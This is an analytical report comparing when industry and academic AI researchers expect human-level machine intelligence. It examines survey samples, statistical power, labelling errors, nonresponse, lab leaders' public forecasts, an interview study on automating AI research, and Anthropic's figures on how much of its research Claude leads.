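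The 2018 survey also cannot be used to compare industry with academia, because the six job roles that Gruetzemacher and colleagues used do not separate the two. People at the meeting devoted to human-level AI gave earlier dates. They may have self-selected in the same way that people suspect industry researchers do, but their answers do not show whether employer mattered.

The 2022 survey also has no published figure for the gap between industry and academic researchers. The AI Impacts results page gives a single HLMI forecast for all respondents, and the later journal article adds that respondents who had studied in Asia again gave earlier dates than those who had studied in North America. The regional gap therefore pointed the same way in 2016, 2019, 2022 and 2023, as a dependable gap would. Nobody has published comparable results by type of employer.

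### A test without a number in 2023

In 2023 Grace and colleagues did examine sector, along with gender, region, start of PhD and citations. Using the 369 respondents whose backgrounds they had looked up, they checked whether these factors were associated with beliefs about when HLMI would arrive and how it would turn out. They report that "most demographic factors" showed no statistically significant association, with two exceptions. Women expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad, and people with undergraduate degrees from Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else.

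Sector is not among the exceptions, so it probably made no significant difference to the dates, though the article's wording is "most" rather than "all". The article gives neither a coefficient nor a 50% year for either sector, so a reader cannot tell whether industry's dates were two years earlier, two years later or the same. A sample of this size could produce an insignificant result in any of these cases.

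An appendix to the article plots HLMI curves by region of study, time in the field and number of citations, but not by sector. The citation groups contain between 53 and 63 people each, about as many as one might expect in an industry group drawn from the same lookup, so the authors were willing to plot groups of that size, as they were in 2016. They may have left out sector because they found no interesting difference. Researchers often don't report the lack of a difference, and this is usually harmless, but readers comparing industry and academic estimates need to know if there wasn't one.

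The article doesn't divide its estimates for full automation of labour or the narrow tasks by sector either. Such comparisons would have relied on few people, because the team's lookup gave it employer labels for about 13% of respondents. At that rate, about 100 of the 774 people who answered the question about full automation would have had a label. Each narrow task received around 250 estimates, of which perhaps 33 would have come from someone with a known employer, and only some of those from industry.

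Grace and colleagues have released anonymised data from 2022 and 2023, so an outsider cannot look up where someone worked and add it to that person's answers. A proper comparison for these years would have to use labels already in the data or come from the team itself.

#### Who did not answer

Another reason to be careful about the direction of the gap is that company researchers were less likely to take part. In 2023, people who worked in industry were only 61% as common among respondents as among nonrespondents, the largest imbalance the team found. The pattern was similar in 2019. In the comparison by Zhang and colleagues, the share with an industry job was almost the same among respondents (35%) and nonrespondents (36%), but 80% of respondents had an academic post, against 68% of nonrespondents. People without an academic post were therefore about 63% as common among respondents (20%)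 as among nonrespondents (32%). Researchers with jobs in both sectors evidently responded more readily than those who worked only for a company.

The surveys make industry timelines look later than they are if the company researchers who didn't respond were mostly busy people at frontier labs who expect human-level AI early. The bias runs the other way if most of them build recommendation systems and find questions about human-level AI silly. Both kinds of researcher exist, but nobody knows which was more likely to ignore the email. The 2019 estimate of the gap is weak enough that a modest imbalance between them could reverse its direction.

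### Why hopes and fears cannot replace dates

The 2023 article does print some numbers by sector, and they are easy to mistake for evidence about timelines. Respondents divided 100% among five possible long-run effects of HLMI on humanity. Grace and colleagues give the median answers:

| Outcome | Industry | Academia |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 12.75% | 10% |
| On balance good | 30% | 25% |
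| Neutral | 20% | 20% |
| On balance bad | 15% | 15% |
| Extremely bad, such as human extinction | 5% | 5% |

The columns do not add up to 100% because each figure is a separate median. Company researchers were slightly more hopeful than academics, but on further questions specifically about human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, both groups again had a median of 5%.

The more hopeful group does not necessarily expect HLMI sooner. Respondents answered on the assumption that HLMI will exist "at some point", so a person could give the same answers whether they expected it in 2030 or 2130. Someone who expects it very soon may be hopeful because the benefits are close or frightened because nobody is ready.

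In the 2019 survey, people's optimism about human-level AI was of almost no help in predicting when they expected it to arrive. The fuller regression included how good or bad each person expected the effect on humanity to be, on a scale from −2 to 2. A one-point rise in optimism was associated with an expected wait about 3% shorter, with a 95% interval from roughly 24% shorter to 24% longer.

Researchers' estimates of when HLMI will arrive and how good or bad the outcome will be also changed at different times. Between 2016 and 2022, the median probability of an extremely good outcome fell from 20% to 10%, while the 50% year for HLMI moved by one year. Between 2022 and 2023, the 50% year moved by 13 years, while the medians for extremely good and extremely bad outcomes stayed at 10% and 5%.

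Optimism and early timelines sometimes go together. In 2023, people who had studied in Asia gave earlier dates, a higher median probability of extremely good outcomes (15%, against 10% for North America) and a higher median probability of extinction (10% against 5%). Inferring this group's timelines from its optimism would have given the right answer, but only by luck. There are no published dates for industry and academia to check the same inference.

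The difference in hope, 2.75 percentage points, is unreliable. People answering such questions mostly choose round numbers, so a median of 12.75% is almost certainly the midpoint between two respondents' different answers. With a slightly different set of people, it might have been 10% or 15%. The article gives no group sizes or margins of error for these medians, and one of its tables contradicts another. In the table with the sector figures, people who had thought a lot about the social effects of such machines have a median of 15% for extremely good outcomes, so at least half of them must have given 15% or more. A neighbouring table shows only 41% of them giving more than 10%. The neighbouring table is more likely to be wrong, because it also fits badly with the survey's overall results on extremely bad outcomes, but the conflict is another reason not to rely much on such a small difference.

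#### Nor can single tasks

Zhang and colleagues tested whether people who gave early dates for particular AI milestones, such as writing a bestselling novel or winning a mathematics competition, also gave early dates for human-level machine intelligence (HLMI). They found no correlation in either of the two models they tried (p = 0.70 and 0.79). So even if company researchers expected such milestones sooner, that would not be good evidence that they expected HLMI sooner.

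This odd result may partly reflect noise, since each respondent forecast only three milestones. People may also think about current systems when asked about a single task, such as folding laundry, but fall back on a general attitude when asked about every task at once. Whatever the reason, a difference between industry and academia on single tasks would not show which sector expects human-level AI sooner.

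### Surveys that asked other questions

Three other surveys come up in this debate, but none asked for an HLMI date. The 2022 NLP Community Metasurvey covered researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that produced chatbots. Grace and colleagues report that it sampled 327 researchers from a target population of 6,323. It asked whether they agreed with a series of statements. For example, 36% agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. Differences between sectors on statements like this can show who takes powerful AI more seriously but not who expects it first, since two people who agree may have dates 60 years apart in mind.

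The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, surveyed 475 people for its 2025 report on the future of AI research. About three-quarters thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics and about a fifth worked in corporate research, so the total mostly reflects academic opinion, although journalists have used it to contrast experts with companies. The question was also about a method rather than a date. A company researcher could doubt that scaling is enough and still expect human-level AI within ten years, because they expect someone to find the missing idea.

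In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a group of 339 experts whom it repeatedly asks about AI's abilities and effects on society. The panel includes computer scientists, AI industry workers, economists and policy specialists. The institute found no systematic differences between the forecasts of these professional groups, but the typical expert expected considerably slower progress than the leaders of frontier labs have publicly predicted.

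This is close to the no-gap view's prediction that ordinary members of the two sectors agree, while some executives differ from them. It is also more recent than anything in the main series. But the institute chose whom to invite, so its industry members may not resemble other company researchers, and are even less likely to resemble the staff who work with unreleased models every day. Lab leaders' public statements are also a different kind of evidence from questionnaire answers. A chief executive who says that something "could" happen by 2027 may not mean that the chance is 50%, and, unlike a panel member, is speaking with an audience in mind.

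### The signs side by side

There is only one comparable estimate, and testing what the three views predict about the gap's direction over time would take at least three or four. It dates from 2019, before ChatGPT and before companies had much to gain from holding back their strongest models, so it is least useful for testing the information view, for which recent years matter most.

| Survey | Who expected human-level AI sooner | Size | Certainty |
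|---|---|---|---|
| 2016, Grace and colleagues | No comparison published | None given | Cannot be judged; the regression left out employer |
| 2018, Gruetzemacher and colleagues | Unclear, because job roles cut across sectors | None usable | Cannot be judged |
| 2019, Zhang and colleagues | Industry, slightly | Academics' wait 9% or 19% longer | Low; the reverse is also compatible with the data |
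| 2016 respondents asked again in 2019, Zhang and colleagues | No comparison published | None given | Only 49 people, perhaps ten of them in industry |
| 2022, AI Impacts | No comparison published | None given | Cannot be judged |
| 2022, NLP Community Metasurvey | Asked for agreement, not dates | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| 2023, Grace and colleagues | Direction not stated | None given | Apparently not significant |
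| 2025, AAAI | Asked about scaling, not dates | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| 2025, Longitudinal Expert AI Panel | Neither, on questions about AI's abilities and effects | No systematic difference | Moderate for the panel; weaker for industry as a whole |

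## How large the gap is and what the samples could detect

In their January 2024 preprint on the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues wrote that most demographic factors "showed minimal influence" on respondents' beliefs about HLMI. In the journal version, they wrote that most factors "did not show a statistically significant association" with the answers, which is a much weaker claim. If sector is one of those factors, the preprint implies that a researcher's employer hardly matters, while the journal article implies only that any difference was too small to distinguish from chance in that sample.

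### What the 2016 sample could have detected

Nobody published a sector comparison for 2016, but the regression that Grace and colleagues ran that year contains enough to work out how precise one would have been. They compared 64 people who had studied in North America with 68 who had studied in Asia, and the difference had a standard error of 0.21 in log years. The standard error is the typical amount by which chance moves an estimate. For a difference between two group averages, it is

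SE = s × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

where n₁ and n₂ are the group sizes and s is the spread (standard deviation) of individual answers within a group. With 0.21, 64 and 68, s comes to about 1.2.

A spread of 1.2 on a log scale means a factor of about 3.3. If the middle forecaster in a group expects HLMI in 40 years, about two-thirds of the group will give estimates between 12 and 133 years. Other published figures imply nearly the same spread. The standard error for question form in the 2016 regression implies a spread of 1.2 if half the respondents answered each form. The 2019 regression by Zhang and colleagues implies 1.2 to 1.3 if it compared 223 academics with about 66 others.

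The regional curves for 2016 cover 211 forecasters. If 21% of them worked in industry, as in the full sample, a sector comparison would have compared 44 people in industry with 167 others. Its standard error would have been 1.2 × √(1/44 + 1/167), or about 0.203.

By the usual standard, a difference is significant if the estimate is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true gap is exactly that large, about half of all samples will produce a smaller estimate, which won't be significant. For four samples in five to give a significant result, the true gap has to be 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in total. Here that is 0.57 log units, which means one sector's wait for HLMI would have to be about 1.8 times the other's (e^0.57 ≈ 1.8). For example, if academics had put HLMI 45 years away, company researchers would have had to put it about 25 years away for the team to have a four-in-five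 chance of detecting the difference.

In the larger 2019 estimate, academics expected a 19% longer wait for human-level AI than industry researchers did. A gap of that size would have been statistically significant in only about one sample in seven. Detecting it in four samples out of five would take about 2,200 forecasters, more than the 1,634 people the team invited. For a 9% gap, the smaller 2019 estimate, it would take about 9,000.

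### How many people had a sector label in 2023

The 2023 survey had far more respondents, but its power to detect a gap depends on how many forecasters had a sector label, which Grace and colleagues do not report. The group sizes in their charts give some indication. The HLMI chart by region of study covers 1,609 of the 1,714 forecasters, while the chart by citation count covers only 229. The team looked up the backgrounds of 369 of the 2,778 respondents, and the same fraction of 1,714 is 228, so the citation chart almost certainly relies on that lookup.

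AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods mentions a demographics question at the end of the questionnaire, which 95% of respondents reached. The regional chart covers 94% of the HLMI forecasters, so the team probably took their regions from that question.

The data on sector seem more likely to come from the smaller sample, though they could come from the larger one. Grace and colleagues list sector among the traits they looked up, and their statement about associations with HLMI beliefs comes directly after their description of the lookup. Industry respondents' median of 12.75% for extremely good outcomes also suggests a small group, because in a large one the two middle answers would almost certainly have been the same round number. However, the team also looked up region and evidently had a second source for it, so they may have had one for sector too.

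The table gives the result for both cases, assuming that 18% of the 2023 forecasters worked in industry, because the actual share is unpublished, and that their answers were as spread out as in 2016. The last column applies each ratio to the survey's overall 50% date, as if that were the academic date. This is a fair conversion if company researchers' whole forecast curves are compressed by the same factor, because their aggregate forecast then changes by that factor too.

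| Survey | Industry and other forecasters | Standard error (log years) | Smallest ratio found four times in five | Academic and industry waits at that ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 44 and 167 | 0.20 | 1.8 | 45 and 25 years |
| 2019 | about 66 and 223 | 0.18 | 1.6 | 41 and 25 years |
| 2023, if only looked-up people had labels | 41 and 188 | 0.21 | 1.8 | 24 and 13.5 years |
| 2023, if everyone had a label | 309 and 1,405 | 0.08 | 1.2 | 24 and 19 years |

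If the team used the smaller sample, the 2023 survey was no better at detecting a sector gap than the 2016 one, despite having almost eight times as many respondents. An estimated ratio would have had to reach 1.5 to be significant, so the team would have correctly reported no significant association even if academics had named 2047 and company researchers 2040.

The team found a regional difference but could still have missed an equally large sector gap. People who had studied in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else, a ratio of roughly 1.6. They made up almost two-fifths of the forecasters, which made that comparison more precise than the sector comparison, where one group was much smaller than the other. With 229 people, the team would have missed a sector gap of the same ratio about a third of the time.

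If all 1,714 forecasters were labeled by sector, a ten-year gap would almost certainly have been statistically significant, so the absence of a significant result would be good evidence that the gap was smaller than that. Yet even this sample would have failed to detect a 19% difference about a third of the time and a 9% difference about four times in five.

These calculations depend most on the spread. The smallest ratio the smaller sample could reliably detect is 1.6 if the spread was 1.0 in 2023, and 2.1 if it was 1.5. The calculations also assume that the analyst adjusts for region and question form and gives extreme answers less weight, as the 2016 team did with robust regression. Extreme answers need less weight because the 2023 team entered "never" as 100,000,000 years. In an ordinary average of log years, a single "never" among 41 company researchers would make the group's wait look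 about 45% longer.

AI Impacts ran a fourth wave of its survey in 2024, and *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* is probably the report on it. If three-fifths of those researchers answered the HLMI question, as in 2023, and all of them had sector labels, a comparison of the sectors could reliably detect a ratio of about 1.3.

### Wrong labels make a gap look smaller

So far the calculations treat every label as correct. Suppose instead that a share m of the people labelled "industry" really belong in academia, and that the same share of those labelled "academia" really belong in industry. Let I and A be the true average forecasts of the two sectors, in log years. The labelled industry group then averages (1 − m)I + mA, and the labelled academic group averages (1 − m)A + mI. Subtracting the first from the second gives

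observed gap = (1 − 2m)(A − I).

If one label in ten is wrong, the measured gap is 80% of the true one, and if one in five is wrong, it is 60%. If half are wrong, the labels carry no information and the measured gap disappears. Wrong labels also make a gap harder to detect. With a tenth of them wrong, the smallest true ratio that the 2016 sample could have reliably detected rises from 1.8 to 2.0.

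The industry and academic groups are unlikely to have equal error rates, because the industry group is so much smaller. If a fraction a of the industry group and a fraction b of the academic group are mislabeled, the observed gap is (1 − a − b) times the true gap. Suppose a coder working on the smaller 2023 sample puts eight academics in the industry group of 41 and eight company researchers in the academic group of 188. Only 7% of all labels are wrong, but a is about 20% and b about 4%, so the observed gap is 76% of the true one.

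People who work in both sectors also shrink the measured gap when they are counted in both groups. In 2019, at least 15% of respondents had posts in both sectors. If their views lie halfway between those of industry-only and academia-only respondents, each of them shrinks the gap half as much as a mislabeled person would. A comparison of everyone in industry with everyone in academia would then show about 70% of the gap between industry-only and academia-only respondents.

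Nobody has published an error rate for these labels. Some errors are likely, since the 2023 labels were best guesses from public data. AI Impacts also drew its invitees from papers published in 2022 and sent the survey in October 2023, so a coder who relied on the affiliation printed on the paper would have missed any job changes in between. If a second person labeled the same profiles independently, the share on which the two disagreed would give a rough idea of m.

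Labeling errors that are unrelated to people's timelines can hide part of a gap, but they can't create or reverse one unless more than half the labels are wrong. The true difference in 2019 may therefore have been somewhat larger than the estimate. If a tenth of the labels were wrong, the corrected academic wait would be 25% longer than the industry wait, instead of 19%. The correction also widens the uncertainty by the same proportion, so the 95% interval would run from 19% shorter to 92% longer, and the evidence for any gap would be no stronger.

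### Company researchers who did not answer

Company researchers were less likely than others to respond in 2023, but the two versions of the paper describe this differently. In the journal, Grace and colleagues write that people in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among nonrespondents. In the preprint, they write that people in industry were 61% as likely to respond "as the base rate", which was 15%. The two descriptions give similar estimates. If 18% of respondents worked in industry, the journal's wording implies that about 28% of those invited did, and that just under 10% of company researchers responded, against 17% of everyone else. The preprint's wording implies that about 30% of those invited worked in industry and that 9% of company researchers responded.

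The 61% figure is an estimate from two samples, of 369 and 589 people. With 18% of respondents in industry, the estimate's 95% interval would run from about 47% to 78%.

This imbalance hardly affects the headline forecast. Company researchers have 18% of the weight in the results when they should have 28%, so the average is off by a tenth of any gap between the sectors. If company researchers expect HLMI ten years sooner than academics, the overall date is about one year too late. (This is exact for an average of dates and approximate for the aggregate forecast, which averages curves.) An error of one year is small compared with the 13 years the headline date moved between 2022 and 2023.

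The low response rate among company researchers makes the estimate of the gap between sectors less precise. If they had responded as readily as everyone else, the smaller 2023 sample would have contained about 64 of them instead of 41, enough to detect a ratio of 1.6 instead of 1.8. The low response rate has little direct effect on the size of the gap, because the comparison uses each sector's average, which doesn't depend on how many people in the other sector responded.

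Unequal response distorts the gap only if timelines affect who responds within a sector, and do so differently in the two sectors. Suppose that in both sectors half the researchers expect HLMI in 10 years and half in 40. The average is 25 years in each, so there is no gap. Now suppose that in industry, people with early dates are 1.5 times as likely to respond. They make up 60% of industry responses, which lowers the industry average to 22 years and creates a false gap of three years. If people with late dates are instead 1.5 times as likely to respond, the industry average rises to 28 years and academics seem to expect HLMI sooner. If people with early dates are 1.5 times as likely to respond in both sectors, both averages fall to 22 years and the comparison correctly shows no gap.

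The factor of 1.5 comes from a debate under AI Impacts' announcement of the 2023 results on the Effective Altruism Forum. One reader argued that a 15% response rate made the risk of bias too high, noting that leading medical journals ask for more than 60%. Another replied that the largest imbalances between groups such as academia and industry were about 1.5-fold, and that a twofold or threefold effect of people's views about risk would be surprising. That seems reasonable for the sample as a whole, because the invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", which gave most recipients little reason to base their decision to respond on their opinions.

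AI Impacts gives further evidence of this kind. Only about 15% of the people who opened the 2023 survey left without answering anything. In 2022, it tried invitations with different institutional logos, including that of an organisation known for its concern about AI risk, and response rates hardly changed. In 2024, it asked people who declined to take part for their reasons. Only 12 gave any, and two of them mentioned wanting to prevent consequences they expected from such research. This evidence is mostly about concern over risk rather than timelines, and none of it separates company researchers from academics.

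Industry researchers may also have responded less because the payment meant little to them. The team paid $50 for a survey that took about 16 minutes, and the sceptical reader on the forum suspected that respondents earned less than nonrespondents and more often worked in universities. If company researchers ignored the invitation for this reason, their absence is unrelated to their timelines and does not distort the gap. Paying more may not persuade them to respond, however. One of the organisers replied that offering $100 the year before had, if anything, lowered the response rate.

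### The gap beside other differences

The 2019 estimate of the gap between industry and academic researchers is small compared with other differences in the same series of surveys and in Zhang's. The table shows each difference as the longer wait divided by the shorter one. The range for sector also includes ratios below 1, which would mean that academics expect human-level AI sooner.

| Difference | Waits for a 50% chance | Ratio |
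|---|---|---|
| Every task or every occupation, 2023 | 24 and 93 years | 3.9 |
| Studied in Asia or North America, 2016 | 30 and 74 years | 2.5 |
| Fixed-probabilities or fixed-years question, 2023 | 17 and 34 years | 2.0 |
| Studied in Asia or elsewhere, 2023 | roughly 17 and 28 years | 1.6 |
| Asked in 2023 or in 2022 | 24 and 37 years | 1.5 |
| Industry or academia, 2019 | not published | 1.1 or 1.2, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 1.7 |

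For 2023, the regional waits of 17 and 28 years are approximate. Grace and colleagues give only the 11-year difference between them, and these figures fit both that difference and the overall wait of 24 years.

Asking for years rather than probabilities therefore changed researchers' answers in 2023 by more than the largest plausible gap between the sectors. The team assigned the two question forms at random, but a small industry group can easily end up with too many of one by chance. In a comparison of 41 company researchers with 188 others, such an imbalance would typically create a false gap of about 6%, and about one time in twenty the false gap would exceed 12%. An analyst can remove it by adjusting for question form, but anyone who compares only the two sectors' averages could mistake it for a real gap as large as the smaller 2019 estimate.

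If the 2019 ratios still held in 2023 and academics put HLMI in 2047, company researchers' date would plausibly lie between 2037 and 2052. They might therefore expect HLMI up to ten years earlier than academics, as is popularly believed, or up to five years later.

Individual researchers differ from one another much more than the two groups do. With a spread of 1.2 and an academic wait 19% longer, a randomly chosen company researcher would name an earlier date than a randomly chosen academic about 54% of the time. If the academic wait were 1.8 times as long, the figure would still be only 63%. Where someone works is therefore a poor guide to their timeline, even if the average gap is that large.

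The surveys provide stronger evidence against large gaps than against small ones. If academics had put human-level AI 41 years away in 2019, company researchers at the edge of the plausible range would have expected it about 17 years sooner, or nearly 20 if a tenth of the labels were wrong. A gap of two decades, the most that selection might produce, is at or beyond the limit of what is consistent with the 2019 data. The gap of months or a few years usually expected under the information view fits those data easily, but so does no gap at all. Even a fully labelled 2023 sample could not reliably distinguish a two-year gap from zero.

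## Whether company researchers know something others do not

The view that company researchers have inside information applies to those who work with unreleased models, but "industry" in the surveys also includes many who never see one. The label covers three groups. Frontier-lab leaders are a few dozen executives and chief scientists whose forecasts reach the public through speeches and interviews. Frontier-lab research staff train and test the models. Other company researchers build smaller systems or adapt models made elsewhere, and they probably know little more about next year's best model than a professor does.

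Surveys of conference authors most easily reach company researchers outside the frontier labs. They miss leaders who have stopped publishing, and they group any frontier-lab scientists with everyone else in industry. Even a precise estimate from the surveys' industry respondents would therefore reveal little about whether people inside the labs know more. The evidence has to come from what lab leaders and staff say elsewhere.

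### What lab leaders have forecast

Lab leaders usually name a capability and roughly how many years away it is, and seldom give a year by which they see a 50% chance of human-level AI. The capability often changes between interviews. On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in August 2023, Amodei said that a model which seems like a generally well-educated person in an hour's conversation could be two or three years away. At Davos in January 2025, Gizmodo reports, he expected systems "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027. Because the capability changed between these forecasts, critics are partly unfair when they complain that his date always stays two or three years away. Chatbots arguably met the 2023 description on time, while the 2025 description is far more demanding and its deadline is the end of 2027.

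Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has given the most useful series of estimates. Fortune (2026) reported in January that he expected human-level AGI in "five to 10 years". A Chinese news report, 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), gives his later estimates as very likely within five years in April, three to five years in June, and two to three years in October. He defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind, but Kanchwala's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* describes it more loosely, as human-level cognition across "a broad range of abilities".

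OpenAI's leaders have given less consistent estimates. Altman said in early 2025 that AGI would "probably get developed" before Donald Trump's term ends in January 2029. When the company launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", as quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026). Brockman also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". Constantin's (2026) headline, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, omitted his hedging. Three days later, 钛媒体's *OpenAI 称年底实现 AGI* (2026) reported that an OpenAI executive considered the work towards AGI 80% done and expected an internal AGI system by the end of the year.

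| Said in | Who | Capability | Expected by | Compared with HLMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Amodei | Seems well educated in an hour's conversation | 2025 or 2026 | Much easier; conversation only |
| Late 2024 | Musk | More intelligent than any single human | End of 2025 | No mention of cost or manual work |
| January 2025 | Amodei | Better than almost all humans at almost all things | 2026 or 2027 | Closest, but "almost all" twice and no cost condition |
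| Early 2025 | Altman | AGI | January 2029, "probably" | Undefined |
| January 2026 | Hassabis | Human-level AGI | 2031 to 2036 | Cognitive abilities only |
| June 2026 | Hassabis | The same | 2029 to 2031 | The same |
| September 2026 | Brockman | "The AGI era" | Perhaps already here | Undefined |
| October 2026 | Hassabis | All cognitive abilities of the human mind | Late 2028 to late 2029 | Cognitive abilities only |

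HLMI requires machines to do every task, including plumbing and surgery, more cheaply than people. Someone who thinks robots will take another 15 or 20 years could accept both Hassabis's date for AGI and the 2047 date for HLMI from the 2023 survey. The difference between those dates combines a difference in definition, three years of news and whatever real disagreement remains, so it does not measure the gap between sectors. Leaders also speak loosely about probability. According to Fortune (2025), Amodei said the milestone "could come as early as 2026", which someone could say while believing the chance was 10%.

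The speed at which Hassabis changed his estimate is more informative than any single date. Taking the middle of each range, his date moved from mid-2033 in January 2026 to mid-2030 in June and spring 2029 in October. In October, someone who reasoned as he does but saw all the evidence four months late would have given a date about 14 months later than his. When estimates change this quickly, a short delay can produce a noticeable gap. But this assumes that he moved because of evidence only insiders could see, and the public had plenty of reasons to move as well. According to the Chinese report, his confidence rests partly on Isomorphic Labs, his drug-discovery company, which had described its system in a technical report in February.

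At least one lab leader seems to have made his forecast without inside information. *Predictions*, an anonymous online collection of lab leaders' views, says that DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg has given AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2028 ever since 2009, the year before DeepMind was founded. The source is weak, but if it is right, even an accurate forecast would not show that he had inside knowledge when he made it.

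### What lab staff have said

No frontier lab appears to have published a poll of its staff on when they expect HLMI, and no outside group seems to have surveyed a random sample of lab staff. Anthropic polled 130 research staff in March 2026, but about their own productivity. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the experts on its panel expect much slower progress than lab leaders do. That panel includes industry workers but was not designed to represent lab staff.

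The largest collective statement by lab employees also gives no date for human-level AI. A post on a Korean programmers' forum, *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026), says that 1,386 employees of frontier companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open statement asking the American government to support international work on ways to control the speed of automated AI development. That is probably more than four times the number of industry researchers who gave an HLMI forecast in 2023, though some signatories may not be researchers. Signing suggests that a person takes rapid automation seriously, but it doesn't show when they expect it. A signatory might expect it in two years, or might expect it in fifteen and think that governments are slow to act.

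#### Twenty-five interviews

The best direct comparison of frontier-lab staff with academics is an interview study, *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 people for 40 to 60 minutes each in August and September 2025. They asked whether and how AI would automate AI research, and about an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems build better AI systems, each faster than the last, until the process no longer needs people.

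The team invited 182 people, and 25 agreed, about one in seven. The team found seven of them by searching for papers on subjects such as recursive self-improvement (AI improving itself repeatedly), and eight through workshops at two machine learning conferences. The other ten came through recommendations and professional contacts, including some from a training programme in AI safety. Interviewers asked participants to suggest people who might disagree with them, which should have widened the range of views a little.

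| Affiliation | People | View of the path to automated AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier lab | 7 | Mostly clear |
| Former frontier lab | 4 | Mixed |
| Academia | 9, including 5 PhD students | Spread out; several saw major obstacles |
| Other companies | 3 | Mostly major obstacles |
| Nonprofits | 2 | Mostly major obstacles |

Frontier-lab researchers mostly thought that steady improvement would be enough. Academics more often thought that a conceptual breakthrough would be needed first, and were more sceptical of explosive growth. The big surveys would have grouped the three people from other companies with the lab staff, but these three mostly saw major obstacles, as many academics did. This is what the information view predicts, although three people is a very small sample.

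There were exceptions in both groups. One professor saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student, while a lab researcher expected change to be much more gradual than an explosion. Despite the contrast between the groups, 20 of the 25 counted the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself recursively.

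Everyone at a frontier lab said they regularly discussed these scenarios, often with encouragement from their superiors. Academics said they seldom considered them, and one said raising them risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". The difference in the groups' estimates may therefore partly reflect what people feel able to say or have had reason to think about, rather than what they know.

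A former lab researcher gave the clearest argument for inside knowledge, citing "first-person experience of how fast things have gone". People in the labs remember the models of two and four years earlier, and the objections that turned out to be wrong. But anyone who had used the public models over the same period could make the same comparison some months later, so lab researchers seem to differ from others more in attention than in information. Lab participants also mentioned that strong believers tend to leave academia for the labs.

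The study is too small to measure the difference between the two groups. Field and colleagues give no exact counts by group for the path question. If, for example, six of the seven lab researchers and four of the nine academics thought the path was clear, a difference at least that large would occur by chance about one time in seven even if the groups did not really differ. The sample was also not random, and one author developed the categories alone. For the charts, the team used Claude to sort participants' positions from the transcripts and did not report how often a second reader would have agreed.

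The main limitation is that the interviewers did not ask for a date in any of the 14 core questions. A researcher may see a clear path but think it is long, or see an obstacle but expect somebody to remove it next year. The interviews are good evidence of how people in the labs and universities reason, and they make it more plausible that the two groups' timelines differ, but they do not show by how many years. Field and colleagues mention two earlier interview studies on automating AI research, which were even smaller, with eight and five participants.

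### What insiders can see

If lab staff do know something others don't, the most valuable part is probably how far AI has taken over AI research, since that determines how fast the next models will come. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says that "the world can't see what's going on inside AI labs" and gives some figures. The main one is that Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February.

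IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) explains how Anthropic arrived at the 26% figure. The company sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into a hierarchy with 378 specific types of task. Claude investigated how staff did each type of work, and a separate Claude model rated how automated it was, using a scale proposed by the research group Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to complete autonomy. AI leads a task when it does most of the work from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at least collaborative, but none was fully autonomous.

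The share of work that AI leads rose from under 1% to 26% in six months, which could surprise an insider enough to change their estimate of when human-level AI will arrive. But the company's own model did the rating, and it would inflate the result if it overestimated Claude's part in a task. The share also does not measure how much faster research goes.

Anthropic's internal evidence on speed is less dramatic, and its figures seem at first to conflict. The median researcher in the March poll reported producing about four times as much with AI. But Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that in August the company did not yet believe its research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI.

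Both could be true, because speeding up part of a process moves the delay elsewhere. Anthropic refers to Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. If AI makes a share p of the work s times as fast and leaves the rest alone, the whole process becomes

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times as fast. With s = 4, the total stays below 2 as long as p is less than two-thirds. So if researchers do 60% of their work four times as fast but still wait as long as before for computing time and code reviews, research as a whole goes about 1.8 times as fast. Anthropic says that human code review has in fact become a bottleneck. A researcher who sees only their own output could easily overestimate the company's overall speed, and their timeline would then be too early *because* of what they had seen at work.

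Another internal result concerns judgement, the part of research that AI has been slowest to learn. Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour, showed models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, which was shown how the session ended, compared the suggestions with what the researcher had done. It rated the best model's suggestion as better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. For 127 other moments, when the researcher's next step had been a good one, it rated the models' suggestions as better only about 20% of the time. People at the company could therefore read the same data differently, with optimists citing the rise and sceptics the 20%.

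Outsiders have had one unusually close look at a company's research, when METR examined how much AI was accelerating work at Anthropic in October 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

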